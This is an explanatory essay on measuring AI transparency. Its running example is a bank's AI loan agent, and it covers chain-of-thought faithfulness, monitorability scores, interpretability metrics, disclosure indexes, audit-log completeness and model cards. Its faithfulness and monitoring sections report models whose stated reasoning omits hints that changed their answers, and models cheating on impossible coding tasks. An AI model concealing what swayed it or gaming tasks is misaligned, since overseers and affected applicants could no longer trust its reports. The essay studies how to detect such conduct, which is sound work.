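Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and got 10,276 switched answers to judge. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

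DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the two studies, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone can change the result substantially. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models by one method, at 98.9%, and seventh by another, at 68.3%. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both were tested with the same questions, hints and judge.

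Even then, a limit on the faithfulness rate could favour the wrong model, because the rate leaves out how often hints change the answer. Hints swayed Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6% of runs on average and Seed-1.6-Flash in 22.4%. Multiplying each figure by the share of switches that the model did not acknowledge gives:

- Qwen3.5-27B: 44.6% × 31.7% ≈ 14%
- Seed-1.6-Flash: 22.4% × 60.3% ≈ 14%

The two models have very different faithfulness rates, but unstated influences changed their answers about equally often. A bank that wants to limit hidden influences should cap how often this happens.

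Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, and a short text has to leave most of it out. When they replaced chains that had failed the hint test with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so those chains had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint. They also sampled many chains for the same question. One small model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, but extra attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in the question's metadata.

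The distinction between an unfaithful chain of thought and an incomplete one matters to someone who wants to know whether chains of thought are worth reading at all. It helps the bank less, because the bank has only the chain that the agent wrote on the day. If that chain leaves out a colleague's remark that swayed the agent, the court will not learn of the remark from it in either case.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, without artificial hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. The bank could test its agent for this by asking whether an applicant's documents show an income above the lending limit and, separately, whether they show one below it. If the agent says yes to both, at least one of its explanations is wrong.

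The bank could also run the hint test on old files. It might add a note saying that a colleague considers the applicant unreliable, see whether the agent picks a different payslip or drafts a harsher letter, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the note. It would need to run each file several times with and without the note, because a language model's output often varies even when the input is the same.

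The chain of thought can help in a dispute only if someone has kept it. Young used a keyword search to compare the models' reasoning with their final answers. In cases where a model switched its answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If the bank stores only the refusal letter, it may be discarding most of the evidence. The chain might also be on the other company's servers, and the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers make internal chains of thought public because it fears developers would start to tidy them up. A contract could still give the bank's auditor access.

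### What a reader can work out from the reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) takes a more practical approach. A second model, the monitor, reads what the first one wrote and answers a question about its behaviour, and the researchers compare its verdict with the known truth. A chain of thought can pass even if it is incomplete, provided it contains enough for the monitor to get the answer right. There are three types of test:

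- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the input, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
- A process test uses problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- An outcome-property test concerns something the researchers can check in the output, for instance whether a model cheated on an impossible programming task.

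The score, g-mean², combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose the bank has 200 test files, and a planted note affected the agent's draft in half of them. A monitor that catches 70 of the 100 affected drafts and clears 90 of the 100 unaffected ones scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A monitor that flagged every draft would score 0, and one that flagged drafts by coin toss would score about 0.25. Simple accuracy would be less useful on real files, where most drafts are presumably unaffected and a monitor could score high by never flagging anything.

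Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally do better with longer chains of thought. Monitors that can read the chain also do substantially better than those that see only a model's actions and final answers. Engels and colleagues ran the same tests on DiffusionGemma and found it about as monitorable as Gemma 4. This gives some support to their lower depth figure, though they suspect the model still does some reasoning that nobody can see.

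OpenAI ran the tests on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains, some of which are empty or nearly empty. The gap narrows when the chains are longer. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper design may have contributed, but say the cause is unclear.

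In some tests, the gap remained even at longer lengths. One of these, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", resembles the bank's problem. Changing the input shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. On the same test, Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than Sol's did. An auditor should therefore read both the agent's letter and its chain of thought, because either may contain something the other lacks.

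OpenAI has published test data and code, and added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5, to their system cards. This makes g-mean² a better basis for comparison than the hint tests alone, but the monitor's mistakes still affect the score. On the impossible programming tasks, Astra scored slightly higher than Sol at longer lengths. OpenAI found that the monitor had wrongly suspected some of Sol's honest attempts, so Astra's higher score did not mean that Astra was easier to monitor.

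A limit on g-mean² would have to specify the tests, the monitor and the length of the chains, and require enough positive cases for the score to be stable. OpenAI says in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said what the limit is. The bank can set a more specific limit for its own agent. It could prepare files in which only one document supports the correct income figure, and require that in, say, 95% of them a monitor can identify from the chain of thought which document the agent used.

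An easier method is to have a language model grade the chain of thought directly. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models of the time scored highly. These grades would help the bank notice if an update made its agent's reasoning harder to follow. But a high grade cannot establish that the stated reason was the real one. The chain "income below the limit, so refuse" would score well on both measures even if the agent actually refused because of a colleague's note.

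### How much of the internal activity tools can explain

Interpretability tools try to read a model's internal activity directly, so in principle they could find an influence that the chain of thought omits. One common kind of tool breaks the activity down into components that people can label, and then rebuilds the original from them. The usual score is the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

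Here a is the recorded activity, â is the tool's reconstruction and ā is the average activity. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

A tool can explain a high share of the variance in a model's activity without explaining the decision at issue. Variance measures how much the activity changes from one input to another, and a small change can decide an answer. For example, the activity in one layer might have two unrelated parts. One tracks the language and layout of the documents and accounts for 95% of the variance. The other tracks which payslip is more recent and accounts for 5%. A tool that reproduces the first part perfectly and misses the second entirely explains 95% of the variance, but nothing about why the agent chose the payslip it did.

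Researchers can also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much of its behaviour is preserved. Engels and colleagues did something similar when they replaced DiffusionGemma's unreadable numbers. Keeping only tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3% preserved its performance on coding, mathematics and science tests. They then examined these tokens on 800 ordinary user prompts. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text. The rest fitted no category, and the researchers could not rule out that they carried something important.

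In one of their examples, they asked the model to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs, the model first drafted the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The later numbers therefore depended on a digit that a reader of the finished text would never see. Recovering every intermediate draft would reveal the digit, but the reader would still have to work out what the model used it for.

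Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences. Developers can train such a tool by scoring how well another model can reconstruct the activity from the description. Sheffield and colleagues warn that if training pushes too hard for accurate reconstruction, the words may become an arbitrary code. The description would then mislead readers despite its excellent score.

Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model works, and Neel Nanda's group at Google DeepMind has stopped making that its main goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the group's turn to methods that it can test on practical tasks. It draws on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple adjustments to the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods. Sheffield and colleagues do not think that tools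 for reading internal activity are mature enough to replace chain-of-thought monitoring. They expect the tools to work even less well on models that can do long reasoning without writing it down.

The share of variance explained depends on the tool, the layer and the texts that researchers feed in, so a difference between 90% for one model and 80% for another may reflect the tools more than the models. If a regulator required "at least 90% of variance explained", a company could comply and still be unable to answer questions about a refused loan. It would be more useful to test the tool on files where the bank already knows which document determined the income figure, and set a minimum for how often the tool identifies that document.

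The bank could not run such a test by itself, because the agent's internal activity is on another company's servers. That company probably doesn't store the activity for each loan file, so 14 months later it would need the same model version and inputs to reproduce it.

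## Measuring what an institution discloses

Outsiders cannot inspect the servers of the company that runs the bank's agent, but they can check what it has published and count the gaps. A disclosure index does this systematically. Its makers list specific questions, called indicators, and give a company a point for each one its disclosures answer.

The main example for AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other firms build products on, such as the model behind the bank's agent.

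### From question to total

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) divides transparency into 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model. The indicators are drawn from earlier research on AI transparency and grouped by stage of the supply chain. In the current list, 34 concern the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use.

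The procedure for the latest edition, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe, went as follows:

1. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on one flagship model, such as o3 for OpenAI.
2. Seven companies wrote a report that addressed all 100 indicators. The team compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with an AI agent searching in parallel.
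3. Two team members independently scored each answer as yes or no, then discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.
4. Each company saw its draft scores and had a week to respond, often followed by emails and meetings.
5. The team added up the points. Every indicator counts equally, so the total is out of 100.

A company's score depends a lot on how each indicator is worded. A company that says only that it licenses data gets no point for its sources, because the indicator requires it to name the five largest, which only IBM did.

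In 2023, the team accepted only information already public, so that others could reproduce the results and companies would have a reason to disclose information publicly. Since 2024, companies have been able to include new information in their reports, which the team then publishes.

This change and the right of reply make the score depend partly on a company's effort. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators after seeing their draft scores, which raised the average total by 9.7 points. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored about twice as high as those that left it to the team. The companies that wrote reports may also be more open, so Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on things anyone can find, such as published code or terms of use. On these, the companies that wrote reports averaged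 4.6 points and the others 3.5. This much smaller gap suggests that a good part of the overall difference comes from writing the report.

### Whether companies became less transparent

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Who compiled the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | the team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | seven companies, and the team for six |

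The 2025 average often appears as 40. No 2026 edition seems to be out as of early December 2026.

The 13 companies scored in 2025 fall into three clusters. IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) average 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15. IBM's score is the highest in the index's history, and the company satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Since scores within the same industry range from 14 to 95, Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much priority each company gives it.

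Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new reporting method. Companies' reports that year included new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

The fall of 17 points in 2025 is even harder to interpret, because the companies, the reporting and the questions all changed. Four companies were new to the index, and they averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by 5 or 6 points. The team had to compile the 2025 reports for two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral. Among the seven that wrote their own reports both times, the average fell by less than 2 points, although that includes a gain of 31 for IBM and a loss of 29 for Meta.

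Even these smaller differences are between answers to different questions. Only nine indicators stayed the same. The team derived another 36 from old ones by rewording, splitting or merging them, and wrote 55 new ones. It also made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore publish the same information as the year before and lose points.

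Individual answers are better evidence of a decline in disclosure than the average is. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. Some companies clearly stopped disclosing information, but the average cannot show how much.

### Two companies with similar totals

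OpenAI scored 35 in 2025 and DeepSeek scored 32. Their results by subject, converted here from percentages to points, are very different.

| Subject | Indicators | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Basic facts about the model | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Access to the model | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Risks | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Release | 8 | 5 | 5 |
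| Monitoring after release | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Safeguards for those who build on it | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All subjects, including those not shown | 100 | 35 | 32 |

The totals would not help an auditor choose between DeepSeek and OpenAI. She would learn more from DeepSeek about how the model is built, but she should expect more from OpenAI about how the company handles security incidents.

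Wan and colleagues also report that the two companies got the same result on 53 of the 100 indicators. Given their totals, both disclosed enough on only ten indicators, and neither did on 43. OpenAI alone satisfied 25 and DeepSeek alone 22. If each company had picked the indicators it satisfied at random, they would have had about 11 in common.

### How far the scorers agree

A yes-or-no indicator is of little use if two careful people answer it differently. In 2025, two scorers gave the same answer in 89.4% of 1,300 cases, up from 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023.

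Raw agreement can look impressive when most answers are the same. xAI scored 14, for example. Two people who each gave it 14 points at random would agree about 76% of the time (0.14 × 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.86), because both would nearly always answer no. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

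A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published figures allow a rough estimate for 2025. The average score before companies replied was about 31. If both scorers answered yes 31% of the time, they would agree by chance in 0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 57% of cases. With observed agreement of 89.4%, kappa would be (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.75, which is good by the usual rules of thumb but well short of perfect.

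The scorers disagreed 138 times, or between 10 and 11 times per company, so a three-point gap like the one between OpenAI and DeepSeek is weak evidence that one company discloses more than the other. The final scores do not show which points were in doubt. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) that the results should show these disagreements, for instance as error bars.

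High agreement also does not rule out mistakes that both scorers share. They work from the same collected evidence, so if a document is missing, both will answer no. Missing documents may be a bigger problem than disagreement between scorers. For the six companies that did not write reports, the AI agent found relevant information that the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the team had to check everything.

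EleutherAI found similar gaps in the 2023 edition. The index's team had marked BLOOM-Z, an open model, as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although the model's paper gave this information. EleutherAI's own scoring gave BLOOM-Z 85%, when the highest official score that year was 54%. The critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, so they were not neutral, but anyone can check the paper for the facts they say it discloses.

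A better test would have two people search for the evidence separately as well as score it. In a similar index of banks, one person might find the page that tells refused applicants how to object, while another might give up after ten minutes. If both people only scored the same evidence, their agreement would not show that the page is hard to find, which could also affect real applicants.

### What a point is evidence of

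A company earns a point for disclosing an answer, whether or not the answer is true. IBM earned one by estimating that its model cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. An outsider would need IBM's accounts to check the figure, and Wan and colleagues say such costs are very difficult to estimate from outside.

A missing point also does not prove that a company has done something wrong. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what model providers disclose after release, treats a low score only as a lack of publicly verifiable information. A company may have told a regulator or a customer in private. Voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour this kind of private disclosure, according to Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*. The bank might get the agent's full version history under its contract, even if the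 company publishes none of it.

A high score also does not mean that anyone can retrace a decision, because none of the 100 indicators measures whether a company can retrace a particular output. All 13 companies publish a change log, but six do not disclose how they number and retire versions, so a customer may struggle to tell which version is in use.

Bommasani and colleagues regard public information as a precondition for holding companies to account. They hoped that comparing companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index would encourage them to copy each other's better practices. In 2023, each of 82 indicators was already satisfied by at least one company, so the researchers saw much room for easy improvement. They also acknowledged that transparency is not the same as responsibility and that companies can game it.

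EleutherAI replied that the index encourages that kind of gaming. In its view, the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, and a large company can hire people to write something for every item on the list. Companies could then use the 82 indicators as instructions for getting a high score.

IBM's 2025 result provides some evidence for both sides. Almost all of its answers follow the format of the team's examples, as one would expect from a company writing to score well. But many of those answers contain information that most competitors withhold, such as the cost of the model and the energy used to train it.

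The two sides also disagree about what deserves points. EleutherAI complained that releasing a model's weights (its parameters) and training data, which it considers the most basic kinds of openness, earned only three points out of 100. The index's team answered that a company with open weights earns points on six indicators. EleutherAI pointed out that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six.

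For retraceability, EleutherAI has the stronger argument about weights. A bank that can download a model can keep the exact file, which may be more useful to it than dozens of published policies. But the 2025 list has only one indicator for open weights. Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released theirs and scored 32, 31 and 26. Wan and colleagues distinguish openness from transparency, which is reasonable for an index of published information.

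Some of the 2025 changes address problems the critics had raised, and one of those critics, Nathan Lambert, reviewed the new indicators. EleutherAI had said it was unfair to ask companies that rent computers how much energy they used, because the owner may not tell them. A company can now earn the point by saying it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it. This is fairer to small companies, but a company that gives no figure can now get the same point as one that does.

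Disclosure can also be scored with partial credit instead of yes or no. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, has 21 transparency questions worth up to 42 points in total. Its 39 models score between 18 and 38. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models share third place with 31 points, or 74%, whereas the company got 35% for o3 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The questions and the models differ, so neither figure measures OpenAI's transparency in general.

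### Grading conduct as well as disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) tries to grade what companies do as well as what they publish. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators concern disclosure, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Others concern conduct and results, including safety test scores, military work and the response to serious incidents.

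Seven outside experts assigned letter grades based on the evidence, though not every expert graded every domain. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

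The domain grades show why conduct needs to be assessed separately from disclosure. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future systems. An index that measured only disclosure would have recorded mainly the B+.

The institute still depends heavily on disclosure. It uses public documents, journalism and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. It says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company that does little about safety from one that does more but keeps quiet about it, so a low grade can mean either.

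Giving experts more freedom also makes agreement harder to achieve and to test. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators and keeping their grades consistent. Ordinary kappa would be a poor test of agreement because it counts the difference between a B and a B− the same as the difference between a B and an F. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, can give larger differences more weight and can be calculated even when experts skip some domains.

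All these indexes rely on people to judge documents, but researchers have also tried to measure the text itself. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (Saxon, Levy and colleagues, 2021) defines disclosive transparency as truth and clarity in communication about what a system does. The researchers used language models to score descriptions of real systems, and the scores correlated with users' and experts' opinions of how transparent the descriptions were. A bank could use a measure like this to compare drafts of its public explanation of how it assesses loans. But the score depends only on the wording, so a clear and detailed explanation could score well even if the bank does not follow the process it describes.

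## Why the volume of documentation does not show that decisions can be retraced

When the woman disputes the bank's refusal, the bank may produce thousands of pages of policies, vendor manuals, audit reports and logs. The court needs a few specific facts, which may not be on any of those pages.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains formally why the volume of documentation is a poor guide to whether decisions can be retraced. It sets out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an AI agent's action, and measures each requirement separately.

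### When an action is logged but not recoverable

Suppose the log shows that the bank's agent called the scoring model at 10:03, but omits the figures the agent sent and the score it received. The log covers the action, but nobody could reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues therefore use two measures, both of which count only actions that matter for compliance or responsibility, such as querying a database, sending a message or approving a letter.

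action coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field / all relevant actions

record fidelity = the average, over the actions that appear in the record, of (needed fields recorded / needed fields)

A field is one item of information, such as a time or an amount. The needed fields are the smallest set that would let someone reconstruct what the action did. A log that records only that each action took place has 100% coverage but close to zero fidelity.

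They add measures for the rest of the audit:

- Lifecycle coverage is the share of a task's phases that the record shows, including retries, approvals and handovers. A coverage of 90% could mean that one step is missing or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also measure the total size of the gaps.
- Policy decidability is the share of rules for which the record shows either compliance or a violation. It applies only to rules that a machine can check, such as "a person must approve the letter before the agent sends it".
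- Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record contains the whole chain of responsibility, from whoever carried out the action back to whoever started the task.
- Integrity strength is a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, someone could change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry is linked to the one before by a digital fingerprint, so any change breaks the chain. At level 3, digital signatures let outsiders verify the record without having to trust the bank's system.

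Lifecycle coverage matters when the final action looks innocent. For example, an automatic check might block the agent's first refusal letter, and the officer might then approve a reworded version. If the log contained only the second version, the approval would look routine. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. If the log doesn't show that an officer overruled the score, it may not have happened or it may have gone unrecorded. The researchers suggest that the system could mark the start and end of every phase.

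### How one missing field defeats a whole class of rules

A rule is undecidable if the record shows neither compliance nor a violation. Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about this:

A rule is undecidable if the record lacks some required field for every step that could supply the required fields.

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. An auditor can decide the rule only if every field in F appears somewhere among the steps in S. One field is missing from all of the steps, so she can't decide the rule, however many events are logged.

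Suppose the bank's log holds 10,000 events from 1,000 refused applications, ten for each. Every event needs five fields. The log is complete and digitally signed, except that the approval entries have no field for the approver. The bank has five rules:

1. The agent must use the current version of the scoring model.
2. The agent must not send a refusal before someone has approved it.
3. The approver must have authority over loans of that size.
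4. No officer may approve more than 30 refusals in an hour.
5. Whoever approved a refusal must not handle the appeal.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Action coverage | 10,000 / 10,000 = 100% |
| Record fidelity | (9 × 1 + 0.8) / 10 = 98% |
| Lifecycle coverage | 100% |
| Integrity strength | level 3 |
| Attribution completeness | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Policy decidability | 2 / 5 = 40% |

Attribution is incomplete for two events per application, the approval and the sending of the letter, because the officer belongs in both chains.

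A supervisor who required only 95% record fidelity would accept this log. If the bank had logged 100,000 events in the same format, the last three rules would still be undecidable. Adding one field to each of the 1,000 approval entries would have made all three decidable.

The proposition depends on the field being necessary. If the whole bank approved only 20 refusals in an hour, nobody can have broken the fourth rule in that hour, whoever the approvers were. The bank might also find the officer's name outside the log, in an email or a staff rota. But it would be relying on luck, and the email would lack the log's protection against tampering.

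### What good records cost, and what survives without them

Such detailed logging need not slow a bank's agent much. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that some of them helped to build. It intercepts each action before it happens, checks it against the rules and writes a signed entry. The median delay over 1,000 actions was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were under about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so an agent that takes ten actions per application would hardly be slower. The delay figures do not cover the cost of storage or of the staff time needed to work out which fields matter. Aegis is also less reliable at recording the full chain of people and agents behind an action than at recording who carried it out.

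Another experiment tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The researchers made several agents choose their words according to hidden statistical patterns, so that anyone with the key could tell which agent wrote each part of a joint text. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, attribution accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 21–24%, though the comparison methods reached at most about 4%.

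This wouldn't help the woman much. The patterns have to be in place before the agents write anything. They could show that a particular agent drafted the refusal, but not which officer approved it. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace. Signing a log today also doesn't prove that nobody altered it last month.

Their evidence that most agents keep poor records is less direct. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, such as tools that accept unchecked input, but the scanner placed only 134 in its highest confidence category. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, the scanner marked about 90% of its 680 initial findings as likely false alarms. Security weaknesses can undermine a record, but counting them does not measure what the record contains. The researchers also used their own tools throughout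 and have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish.

### Scoring the evidence in four logs

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, examines whether the logs behind an AI safety test contain enough information to reconstruct the decision that the test is about. His program makes 12 checks, such as whether the log identifies the exact model version, the tools the agent could use and what graded the agent's work. It scores each check 1 if the information is present, 0.5 if it is partial and 0 if it is missing, then averages the scores.

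| Log | Missing | Partial | Present | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding session donated by a user | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| Graded web research task | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| Test run with a stand-in for a real model | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.667 |
| Artificial log, built as a good example | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.833 |

The log with the best score is therefore one that Solozobov constructed himself. The two lowest-scoring logs have the same score but different gaps. The coding log does not show what graded or monitored the agent. The research log does, but its record of messages and tool calls is incomplete.

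Even these low scores are somewhat too high, because two of the 12 checks cover the purpose of the assessment and a statement of remaining uncertainty, which the assessor or the scoring program supplies rather than the log. Without those two checks, the coding log would score (5 × 0.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.35.

None of the four logs met the conditions for replaying the decision with something changed, such as the agent's permissions. The three logs that Solozobov did not construct also lacked the exact model version. If a bank with a log like these reran the woman's application with a different payslip, it could not be confident that the result reflected the original system.

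Four logs are far too few to show how common such gaps are, and Solozobov does not present them as a representative sample. Nobody had prepared the two public logs as evidence. He also chose the checks himself, and his program so far tests only some of the conditions for a replay. His most useful comparison is between two artificial logs of the same billing conversation, with the same successful outcome. One scored 0.542, and the other, which also contained the exact model version and details of the grading and monitoring, scored 0.667.

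### When the record is complete but false

All these scores depend on whether information is present. Solozobov notes that a claim can be both reconstructable and false, but other measures make this easy to forget.

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) defines "decision reconstructability" for a warehouse robot. A decision scores 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a rationale, and 0 otherwise. In a simulation of 500 decisions, the average was 98.1%, though Temel also reports 23 incomplete records, which would make it 95.4%. The simulated faults included rationales cut short and alternatives that took too long to generate, but no wrong rationales. A robot that logged "pedestrian detected" as the rationale for every stop could score 100% even if a faulty sensor caused half the stops.

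The bank's agent could pass in the same way. Its rationale field, like a chain of thought, could misstate the reason for a decision, giving "income below limit" when a colleague's note had actually swayed the agent. The field would still be filled in, record fidelity would be unaffected, and the bank's digital signature would prove only that nobody had changed the misleading reason since it was signed.

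People can also fill in fields without doing what the fields describe. The officer might tick a "human review" box for every letter, whether or not they reviewed it. A stricter check can catch some of these gaps. Solozobov built two artificial logs of a payments agent, both naming the same monitor. The monitor scored all three risky steps in the first log but only one in the second. A check for the monitor's name passes both logs, but a check for a score on every risky step rejects the second. Neither check can establish that the monitor's judgements were right.

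The bank could similarly record how long the officer had the application open. If it was open for only two seconds, that would be good evidence that he didn't read it, but he could also leave it open for five minutes without reading it.

### What developers write in model cards

Much of the documentation a bank receives describes a model in general. The usual format is a model card, a short document about how developers trained a model, what it is for and where it fails. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 43% of the site's models had a card in October 2022, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

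| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and often left out how well it worked. The cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and were more likely to include the other sections. Length is therefore some guide to how many subjects a card covers, but less of a guide to the quality of the content, because Liang and colleagues detected sections by searching for keywords. Among the 100 most downloaded models, about 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model in production. A disclaimer may protect the developer without helping the bank find out which applicants the model gets wrong.

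The cards are four years old, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) has a newer but much smaller sample of 100. More than 90% of these covered the model's design, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability.

Developers have a reason to write longer model cards whether or not the cards help auditors, because detailed documentation may increase downloads. One of Liang's colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The first batch of 26 showed no clear effect on downloads, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. Downloads of the second batch of 16 rose by 29%, with no significant change in a comparison group. Liang and colleagues also point out that model cards, unlike scientific papers, are not peer reviewed.

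The vendor also writes the card before the woman applies, so even a perfect one could not show which payslip the agent used.

### Which materials let others repeat the work

Research papers offer a more direct test of documentation, because other researchers can try to reproduce the results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the others without contacting the original researchers.

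| What the original researchers shared | Studies attempted | At least partly reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Data only | 15 | 5 (33%) |

With so few studies, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Gundersen and colleagues also counted a study as reproduced if the experiments they finished gave matching results, but they finished every experiment for only three of the 22 studies.

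They also recorded what went wrong. Problems with the data were the most damaging. Attempts to reproduce a study failed in all five cases where the dataset described in the paper did not match the version online, and in all four where the paper did not explain how the researchers had divided the data between training and testing. Poorly documented code seemed to matter much less. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced all three studies in which it was unclear which version of the code the researchers had used. But they could not reproduce either of the two studies that shared code only in a form nobody could read.

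This suggests that a working copy of the model is more useful to the bank than a long description of it. More than half the papers described their implementation ambiguously, and the code could resolve the ambiguity. The bank should also store the payslip it used, because a reference to "the applicant's latest payslip" is a poor substitute for the document, as a dataset's name is for the dataset.

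The finding about code versions probably doesn't apply to the bank. A study can reach the same conclusion with slightly different numbers, but a tiny change in the woman's score could turn a refusal into an approval, so the bank has to know exactly which version of the code it ran.

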